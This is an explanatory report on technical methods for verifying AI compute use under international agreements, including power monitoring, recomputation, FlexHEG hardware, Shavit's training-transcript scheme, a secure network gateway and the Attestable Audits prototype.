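Electricity use is harder to hide than software, and a utility company usually meters it independently of the operator. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that five included power monitoring.

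To estimate compute from a power reading, a verifier needs to know how many operations the chips perform per joule. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At 40% utilisation, each chip then performs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would draw about 20 megawatts, and its energy use over 90 days would again imply 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate relies on the same utilisation assumption as before, and it also depends on the type of chip. A verifier who mistook newer, more efficient chips for H100s would underestimate the compute.

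High power use doesn't show that a site is training AI, either. Ansari points out that climate simulations, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for long periods. No published study measures how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training. Without this false-positive rate, a regulator can't tell whether a suspicious reading is strong evidence or almost none. A regulator could still use power data to check a site's declaration, for example by asking for an explanation if the site uses twice as much electricity as its declared work requires.

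Power and heat can also help find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, and may miss smaller ones. A site of that size with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would pass the EU threshold in about 29 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months.

Public records don't show where many AI chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites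 is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. If Kaplan is right about algorithmic progress, that amount is shrinking quickly.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Chip-hours and power readings show how heavily a cluster was used. To check what it computed, a verifier can repeat some of the work, a method called recomputation. The operator records each job's model, input, settings and output. The verifier picks some records at random, reruns those jobs on a machine it trusts, and compares the outputs. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely on recomputation.

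An honest rerun often gives a different answer because computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which the machine rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds up millions of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator has divided the model among chips, and how many other customers' requests the machine is processing at the same time. Even a correct computation may therefore fail to match bit for bit (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Hawkeye*).

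These tiny differences can change the text a language model writes. The model writes one token at a time, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one it picks. Everything after that token may then differ. He and Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times on one large model, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different replies.

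#### Accepting small differences

One solution is to measure how far an output deviates from the rerun and to accept small deviations. Karvonen and colleagues developed such a test in *DiFR*. When a model chooses a token, it first computes a score for every candidate, then the software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. If the operator and the verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, or seed, the noise is identical on both sides. Any disagreement must then come from rounding or from a real change in the computation. For each token, the verifier calculates

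δ = (ℓᵥ + *T*·gᵥ) − (ℓₒ + *T*·gₒ)

where ℓ is a token's score, g its noise and *T* the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. The subscript *v* marks the token that the verifier would have chosen, and *o* the one that the operator reported. If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. If rounding tipped a close decision, δ is small, while a token from a different model often gives a large value. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range it has seen in honest runs. It can process a finished reply all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

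Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. When they secretly replaced the model with a compressed 4-bit version, which takes fewer resources to run, the test detected the swap almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The subtler change of compressing only the model's working memory to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect in the two smaller models.

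The test worked less well when the verifier had to accept honest results from several types of GPU. For the largest model, the standard version could no longer reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, although a version that gave more weight to rare, large deviations could. One piece of software, run honestly, deviated about as much as the 8-bit compression did, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Someone has to decide how much deviation to accept, and an operator will want the limit to be loose.

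Karvonen and colleagues also tested short fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which the operator would have to save while generating the reply. With these, they could detect the 4-bit version after only two tokens. But an operator could feed any text through the correct model and save a valid fingerprint, so this method can't show that the model produced the text.

Agents and other multi-step systems need an even looser comparison, because two correct runs may use different words or get different results from a web search. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes fixing a distance measure and a maximum distance for each step before the work begins. A rerun counts as a match if its distance from the original result is within that maximum. If the maximum is too large, false results will pass however many jobs the verifier reruns.

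#### Removing the differences

The other solution is to make the rerun match exactly. Forcing a GPU to add numbers in a fixed order used to slow it down considerably, but experiments in 2026 largely avoided the slowdown. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that outputs on NVIDIA hardware can be identical to the last bit without slower settings, if the operator records the chip model, the exact weights and how it divided the work among chips. For some software, the operator must also record how many requests the machine processed together. The result doesn't cover software that uses floating-point atomics, operations in which the order of additions is unpredictable.

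*EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial-style service, with the same interface as OpenAI's, that takes a stricter approach by controlling every layer of hardware and software. The paper reports exact reproducibility with negligible loss of speed. Each reply comes with a receipt, and anyone who sets up the same environment can rerun the request. An exact match is easier to interpret than a statistical score and needs no threshold. But exact matching also requires much more cooperation from the operator, who has to keep accurate records of the setup and let the verifier copy it.

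#### How many jobs to rerun

The verifier doesn't need to rerun much. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection, whether the cluster produced a million records or a trillion. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* concludes that so few checks are needed that the verifier could emulate the GPU in software on ordinary processors, which is very slow but avoids having to trust an AI chip. If only one record in 10,000 is false, however, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks for the same chance of detection.

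The verifier also needs the model's weights, which are available for open models. The developer of a closed model would have to let the verifier rerun the work somewhere both sides trust, such as an enclave or a guarded room in the data centre. These experiments all checked models in use, but the legal thresholds concern training. Proposals for checking training similarly depend on stored transcripts of the training run and are still only designs.

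Recomputation doesn't solve the completeness problem either, because an operator who trains a secret model will leave the training out of the records. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, even an unexplained 5% of chip time would be enough to pass the EU threshold in about two months.

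## Designs for verifying compute use that have not been built at scale

Bills, power readings and reruns can confirm work that an operator has declared, but the operator still keeps most of the records. Researchers have designed hardware that would keep its own records on the AI chip, in a sealed box around it, or on the cables that leave the building. They hope these records could also support the claim that a forbidden training run did not take place, which is harder to show than that declared work did.

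A verifier can't directly observe that a training run didn't happen, so it has to rule the run out by elimination. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed showing that a developer had not carried out a forbidden run partly by proving which runs it had carried out. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) If the known runs used all the available time on all the chips, the developer could not have carried out another run on them.

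Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm that declared jobs took up 98% of those hours, 144,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. At an H100's full 16-bit speed, they could yield about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold. If 2% went unaccounted for every month, the total could reach the threshold in about 20 months, so the verifier has to keep a running total of the gaps. It also has to check that the declared jobs needed the time they took. This calculation covers only chips the verifier knows about, so the completeness problem remains.

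### Counters already on the chip

AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a verifier could use these counters to learn how many operations a chip performed, how it accessed memory and how heavily it used its links to other chips.

To turn the counters into a meter, the chip's firmware would read them at intervals, add the readings to a running total and sign it with the chip's key. The verifier would check the signatures and add up the totals for all the chips. The signed totals would show how many operations each chip had performed, but not what they were for.

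A regulator could not install a meter without the manufacturer's help, because chips with a feature called secure boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This restriction also stops an operator from installing a version that undercounts. Shavit cites as a precedent NVIDIA's use of signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. As with attestation, the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer. NVIDIA would also have to change its confidential mode, which currently switches the counters off.

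Petrie and Aarne think firmware changes would be among the fastest to deploy, but they warn that existing chips have limited hardware security and that secure boot doesn't stop every physical attack.

### A second processor in a sealed box

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would measure compute use outside the AI chip's own circuits. A small auxiliary computer, called the guarantee processor, would monitor the chip, and a physical enclosure would protect both from tampering. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Two members of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency co-wrote this interim report.

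A separate guarantee processor is easier to trust because it can be simple. Its designers can publish the whole design without revealing an AI chip maker's secrets. Outsiders can then scan randomly chosen units and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying three processors from different manufacturers, running the same program on all of them and using the majority result if they disagree.

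In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. They call this an interlock. It lets the guarantee processor monitor the chip's inputs and outputs without needing access to its internal workings. The processor can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The network card, which connects each server to the rest of the cluster, is already on such a data path, and operators can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. A card could also read the AI chip's memory directly, although NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks such reads by other companies' devices.

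The guarantee processor could check that the AI chip did the calculations it reported by repeating a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

#### Counting every operation once

A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which makes it hard to add up their work without counting some of it twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, labelled with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

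Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip:

1. Before a job begins, the operator switches each AI chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations. It could take the figure from the performance counters, work it out from the chip's instructions or estimate it from power use.
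3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session number it knows with the count for each.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sessions that are new to it. For a session it already has, it keeps the higher count.

In the example, chip B's message now carries two entries, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Chip A already has the first, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000. The log takes up roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete record of every operation would grow by a gigabyte every second for a cluster of 100,000 chips, too much for each chip to keep a copy.

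When the developer exports the finished model, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. The log's total is the number of operations that could have influenced the weights, so it may include some that had no effect. It may also leave out work whose results a chip never passed on, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training text.

#### Data from outside

A developer could try to hide earlier work by bringing its results into the cluster as if they were ordinary data. The guarantee processor therefore hashes all data that enters the cluster and records the hash and the amount in the log. An auditor who has inspected the same data, for example to confirm that people wrote it, publishes a matching hash. Small amounts can enter without an explanation, but the log keeps a running total so that they can't add up to a large amount unnoticed.

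Petrie and Aarne propose a waiting period for data that no auditor has inspected. The guarantee processor would accept the data only if someone had registered its hash long enough ago. In their example, each run is limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and the wait is three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by feeding the result of each run into the next would need ten runs and about 30 months. The rule would slow a violation but not prevent it, which may be enough if the aim is to give other countries time to react. It would also inconvenience honest developers, who often want to train on fresh data or data from users.

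A certificate of this kind can show that a particular model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. To show that no model took more, the verifier needs guarantee processors on all the developer's chips and a way to account for every chip. Alternatively, the processors could enforce the limit themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe an interlock that blocks chips from combining their results if the total compute would exceed a limit, unless the owner has a licence for a higher limit.

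#### The enclosure

All of this depends on the physical enclosure, which is a box rather than an enclave that a processor creates in its memory. One version that Petrie and Aarne describe is tamper-evident, meaning that it shows marks if someone opens it. This is enough if inspectors visit regularly and can wait until the next visit to learn of a violation. Seals and round-the-clock cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, could provide much of this evidence.

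A tamper-responsive box erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip as soon as it detects tampering. A fine conductive mesh runs through the box's walls, and sensors detect the change in the mesh's electrical properties if anyone cuts it. The box could disable the chip by, for example, setting off thousands of microscopic one-way switches in the chip's circuits. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. A developer could not remove such a chip from the scheme and keep using it, so this version could support a promise about future behaviour.

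IBM and Private Machines already sell boxes like this for small security processors, and both have products with the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware. AI chips are harder to enclose because some give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant is a weak point. AI chips also break down. If a box holds one chip, the operator can replace the whole box, but a box that holds dozens needs spare chips inside because nobody can open it for repairs.

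It is uncertain whether any enclosure could keep out a government. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether state attackers could get into the best enclosures. A year later Petrie and Aarne judged that such attackers probably could, at an unknown cost per device. If that cost is high, the design could still work, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and inspectors need to find only one damaged enclosure.

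#### Who controls the rules

Whoever can update the guarantee processor's software can decide what the AI chip is allowed to do. Petrie and Aarne therefore proposed that the processor accept an update only if a set number of named parties had signed it, such as five out of seven governments. To make sure operators install updates, the chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Petrie and colleagues recognised that this could become a way to impose ever stricter rules, so they suggested letting owners return at any time to a minimal set of rules that restricted only the size of clusters. But the parties couldn't fix a security flaw in that minimal version without the owners' cooperation.

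#### What exists

Neither report describes a complete FlexHEG system. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that they were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. These can help identify a workload, but the prototype is much simpler than an interlock that reads and encrypts a chip's traffic.

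Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure and 10 to 40 for designing the guarantee processor. They consider the most significant breakthrough to be software that records what thousands of chips are computing together and checks it against a rule. They estimate about 24 person-years for the recording and at least 4 for the simplest rule checks. A large AI data centre costs far more than this, so money is probably less of an obstacle than getting chip makers and data-centre operators to install the finished system.

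### Snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit's scheme uses firmware on the AI chip itself, without a second processor, to occasionally save evidence of what the chip is training. The developer later has to explain that evidence.

The firmware pauses the chip and copies the model weights from its memory. It does this at random moments so that the developer can't prepare. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only a slice of the weights. The chip keeps a hash of the snapshot, and the developer stores the snapshot itself.

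The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. The same settings and data produce almost exactly the same weights each time, so a snapshot of the weights can identify the run that produced it. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip can ask for the matching transcript. The verifier can learn from the transcript how much compute the run used, what data it included and how the resulting model performs on tests.

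#### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They need to find only one chip that took part in a violation to catch it.

If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer owns 100,000 H100s, a run at the limit would occupy about 3,800 of them for 30 days at full speed. Shavit assumes each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips used would save at least one during the month. A chip chosen at random from the 100,000 would have a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run, and 63 inspections a month would give a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit arrives at 771 inspections a year for a run of almost exactly this size. Strictly, that figure applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot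 saved before a run reaches the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

Shavit also calculated that a developer would gain little by using fewer chips for longer. Each month's sample would be less likely to include one of those chips, but there would be more monthly samples.

Worldwide monitoring would be a much larger job. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten's more recent figure of 20.2 million frontier chips would roughly double the number of inspectors, if those chips were equally fast. Monitoring would also take more inspectors as chips get faster and as developers need less compute to reach the same capabilities.

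#### Proof-of-learning

A developer could submit a false transcript, so the verifier needs a way to test it. Shavit borrowed a method from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Whoever trained the model should have a full set of checkpoints, while a thief has only the final weights.

The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier one, *W*ᵢ, repeats the *k* training steps that follow it and gets a new set of weights, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. It then compares these with the checkpoint that the developer supplied, *W*ᵢ₊ₖ, and accepts the pair if

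‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε allows for the small differences that arise even in an honest rerun. The verifier repeats only a small part of the training, so the test takes far less compute than the original run.

Researchers soon found ways to fool the original method, and Shavit's proposal needs a stronger one because it must catch developers who break a treaty. A thief has only the final model and wants to spend less than it cost to train, but such a developer has the true transcript and, to disguise it, may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Shavit defined the problem of verifying a transcript from such a developer but left a provably secure and efficient solution to later work.

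#### The neutral cluster

Transcripts contain a developer's most valuable secrets, so Shavit proposes testing them on a cluster that both sides trust:

1. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript's settings, data and checkpoints, along with the snapshot hashes that they are supposed to explain.
2. The verifier chooses which parts to test.
3. The developer loads the real files onto the neutral cluster, which hashes them and confirms that they match.
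4. The cluster repeats the chosen stretch of training. It checks the result against the developer's checkpoint and the snapshot from the inspected chip.
5. The cluster runs any tests that the agreement requires, such as measuring the finished model's performance on a benchmark. It reports only whether the developer passed.

The verifier has to trust that the checking cluster computes correctly, and the developer has to trust that it leaks nothing. Shavit would give it no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or the verifier and developer could oversee it together. It can be much smaller than the cluster it checks, but it needs compatible chips, so the parties might have to build a separate checking cluster for each type of chip.

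Shavit presents all this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. The firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, developers would need a way to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs and might be impossible to upgrade.

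#### Testing transcripts on small models

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud built and tested part of the scheme in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They wanted to check every stretch of a transcript without repeating much of the training.

Their main test relies on a model's short-term memory. Right after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

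*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where *d* is a piece of training text, *W* is a checkpoint, and the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. If the transcript is honest, *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If the developer invented the checkpoint, there should be no jump. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the text, which is cheaper than training it.

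The design also makes it harder to invent a transcript after the fact. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to set both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the dataset would change both, so a developer can't pick data to fit weights it already has.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes up to 1 billion parameters. Then they simulated several kinds of false transcript:

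| False transcript | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | An abrupt change in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Artificial checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in memory for the data supposedly used |
| Extra data that the developer did not report | Not the memory test, but an unusually large change in the weights, then retraining that stretch |
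| Less data than the developer reported | Weak memory for part of the reported data |

The new tests used 1% of the data and added about 1.3% to the compute needed for training. That figure excludes retraining suspicious parts of the training run, a more conclusive check that takes more compute.

The results are encouraging for the method but provide little evidence about frontier models. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (estimated at six operations per parameter per token), less than a millionth of the EU threshold. The memory effect was clearer in the larger Pythia models, which suggests that size alone wouldn't eliminate it, but it was weaker towards the end of training.

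Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and offer no proof that the tests are secure. The tests can miss small additions of data, so they cannot establish that a developer avoided a particular copyrighted book or that nobody planted a hidden behaviour in the model. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. In these experiments the verifier sees the data and weights, so a real inspection would still need something like the neutral cluster.

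The protocol's most serious limit today is that it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers now use a lot. It requires the developer to finalize the data before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data during training. At best, a verifier could use the protocol for the earlier stage, when the model learns from a fixed collection of text, and would need another method for the rest.

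### Recording all traffic at the edge of the data centre

The guarantee processor and the neutral cluster must each be acceptable to two sides that may distrust each other's chip makers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to verify that a factory has made a chip as designed. No single technique in the survey gave enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, so Cankaya and colleagues designed a recording device with no processor that both sides have to trust.

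The Secure Gateway Device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It records everything that goes in or out, without looking inside the chips, so that the operator can later be asked to account for the traffic. A developer who secretly trained a model would have to send the results out through the device to use them elsewhere, and would have no honest explanation for that traffic.

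#### What happens to a message

Each message passes through the following steps on its way out:

1. A component called an active warden removes places where the operator could hide information. Network messages contain fields that the sender can fill in freely, and the warden overwrites them with fixed or random values.
2. The warden holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
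3. A second component hashes the contents of a group of messages.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate cable. The messages themselves continue to their destination.

Incoming messages go through much the same process. The operator keeps a copy of all the contents, and the verifier keeps only the hashes.

If either side controlled the warden's random values, it could use them to send hidden messages. The two sides therefore generate the values together using a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. If the operator picks 0110 and the verifier picks 1010, they write 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

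Each side also uses passive optical splitters to watch the components it doesn't trust. A splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, sending the same signal down two paths, and it has no software that anyone could corrupt. Cankaya and colleagues describe relying on these splitters as placing the root of trust in physics. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. Others let both sides check that the warden used the agreed random values.

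If a hash covered only a word or two, the verifier could work out the text by hashing every likely word and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend hashing longer stretches, for example 100 network messages at a time.

#### Checking the record

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the requests and replies covered by each hash to a secure facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the original stream of messages and hashes it. If the new hash matches the original, the operator has accounted for that traffic.

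The formula for reruns, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, also gives the chance that *k* checks catch at least one false record when a fraction *p* of the records are false. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks. The chance that every check misses is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of finding a false record.

Whether 0.1% is strict enough depends on the size of the cluster. If every record represents the same amount of work, 0.1% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s is equivalent to 100 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold. In a cluster ten times as large, 0.1% would exceed the threshold within a year, and the verifier would need about ten times as many checks to limit hidden compute to 100 chips' worth.

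After enough successful checks, the verifier can reason by elimination, as in Shavit's scheme. If the declared work would have kept the chips busy, the operator had little time or capacity for anything else. But matching hashes show only that the declared work took place, so the verifier must also know how many chips the site contains and how long the work should have taken on them.

#### What has to be true

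The design assumes that information can leave only through the device. Someone has to monitor the building physically for hidden cables, radio links or other connections, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others. The problem is large because the operator owns the site and its staff work there every day. The secure facility that reruns the work poses a similar problem. The device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but the facility handles the operator's secrets and decides whether the operator has passed, so the parties still have to agree on how to run and monitor the facility.

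The rerun must also reproduce the original output very closely. Cankaya and colleagues consider the small remaining variations the largest gap in their scheme, because an operator could hide information in them. They hope progress on exact replay will close this gap.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for clusters that answer customers' requests, where most outgoing traffic is model-generated text that a verifier can reproduce. They do not say how to replay a training run. The device also can't stop secret work inside the building. It can only make the results hard to take out, and it would not detect a model that the operator trained and used on site without sending much data out. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the network between the chips, which would record the computation more directly, and say they are working on a description of these taps.

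#### Cost and state of development

Storage would be affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second and put each token in its own 200-byte message. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sending several tokens per message and compressing the records could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

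Cankaya and colleagues call the proposal conceptual, though they have run a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. The cluster they imagine would send out around 40 gigabytes per second, some 8,000 times as much. They wrote the simulation in Python, which is slow for this purpose, and other researchers have built wardens that handle 100 gigabits per second. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar hardware to record or filter traffic. The parts therefore look feasible, but the experiments Cankaya and colleagues describe do not show that the parts work together or withstand an attack. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, using one server to run a model, one gateway and one server to check the results.

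## Laboratory prototypes of attested audits and model records

A certified audit can run on a single machine, so it is much easier to build than a system for monitoring a data centre. Several research groups have built working prototypes. They used public models and tests and played every role themselves, from developer to customer.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, wanted users to be able to check that the model answering them is the one that an auditor tested. They assumed that the developer will not share its weights, that the auditor will show its test only to a regulator, and that the computer belongs to someone else. The protocol has six security goals:

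1. Model verifiability: the attestation contains hashes of the model's weights and code.
2. Audit verifiability: the attestation ties each result to an approved version of the audit.
3. Confidentiality: the auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions.
4. Transparency: anyone can look up the hashes of the enclave's software, the model and the audit, and can repeat the steps that built the software.
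5. Statelessness: nothing from one user's session remains in the machine for the next.
6. Output verifiability: a user can confirm which model wrote a reply.

The protocol has to withstand an attacker on the network who reads or changes messages, and a machine operator who copies the memory or resets the virtual machine to an earlier state. It is not designed to stop an attacker from blocking the audit.

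The auditor and the regulator first agree on the audit's code and test data. The work then happens in three stages, each in a new enclave. Each enclave creates its own pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation of its software and public key.

#### Preparing the model

Some enclaves have too little memory for a full-size model. In this optional first stage, the developer can have an enclave make a smaller copy:

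1. The developer checks the enclave's attestation, encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and uploads them.
2. The enclave decrypts the weights and stores each number in fewer bits, which engineers call quantization.
3. It hashes both the original and the compressed model.
4. It returns the compressed model to the developer in encrypted form. It publishes an attestation of the two hashes in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter later without detection.

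The log entry shows that the compressed file was made from the original, which a verifier could not tell from the hashes alone. Schnabl and colleagues write that a developer could then serve the full model and convince others that the audit of the compressed copy is a valid approximation. But the attestation only shows how the enclave made the copy, so someone still has to test whether the two models behave alike.

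#### Running the audit

1. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a new enclave. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data.
2. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither side's code can interfere with the software that takes the measurements.
3. The test code produces a single overall result, such as a score.
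4. The enclave publishes the result in the transparency log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the audit. It then shuts down.

The signature should cover the score in any implementation. Schnabl and colleagues write that theirs does, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately.

A member of the public sees a score and two hashes in the log. The hashes do not show the test questions, so the reader has to trust the regulator's judgement that the test was good.

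#### Checking the model later

1. The enclave that will serve the user downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own.
2. The developer loads the model. The enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one.
3. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave runs the model and returns the reply with a new attestation, which covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

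If the reply is dangerous, the user can take it to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users may still be able to work out parts of a secret model by sending it many prompts.

The last stage works only if the service runs its models in enclaves and passes the attestations on to users. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two large services that companies use to access AI models, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, don't offer this through their programming interfaces. Both companies sell enclaves as separate products, so a developer could use those enclaves to build such a service.

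### What the Attestable Audits test cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a service that isolates virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. The service offered no protected GPU, so the model ran on a CPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter to fit in memory.

They took 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, XSum asks for short summaries of documents, and ToxicChat contains messages from real users, some of whom were trying to provoke offensive replies. For comparison, they ran the same prompts on three machines without enclaves:

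| Machine | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues ran benchmarks in an enclave at 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary four-core machine ($5.80 / $2.61) and about 48 times the cost of a GPU ($5.80 / $0.12). The paper's introduction says the benchmarks ran at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure compares the four-core machine with the GPU ($2.61 / $0.12).

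Most of this difference comes from the lack of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor. It cost twice as much per hour because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine, part of which runs the host system outside the enclave. They expect a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary use, but they did not build one.

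The low speed limits what an auditor can learn. In the enclave, the model gave toxic replies to 12 of the 500 ToxicChat prompts, or 2.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 4.2%. To estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, the auditor would need about 3,600 prompts. If each reply were 100 tokens long, the enclave would take more than two days to generate the replies, while the GPU would take half an hour.

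It is unclear how much the compression affected the scores. Schnabl and colleagues list an MMLU accuracy of 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU. But the enclave's score rises to 57.4% when they leave out answers that their software could not read, and they also give a GPU score of 54.6% without explaining why it is lower. If the lower GPU score includes unreadable answers and the higher one leaves them out, the gap is only 3.2 percentage points with those answers and 1.5 without them.

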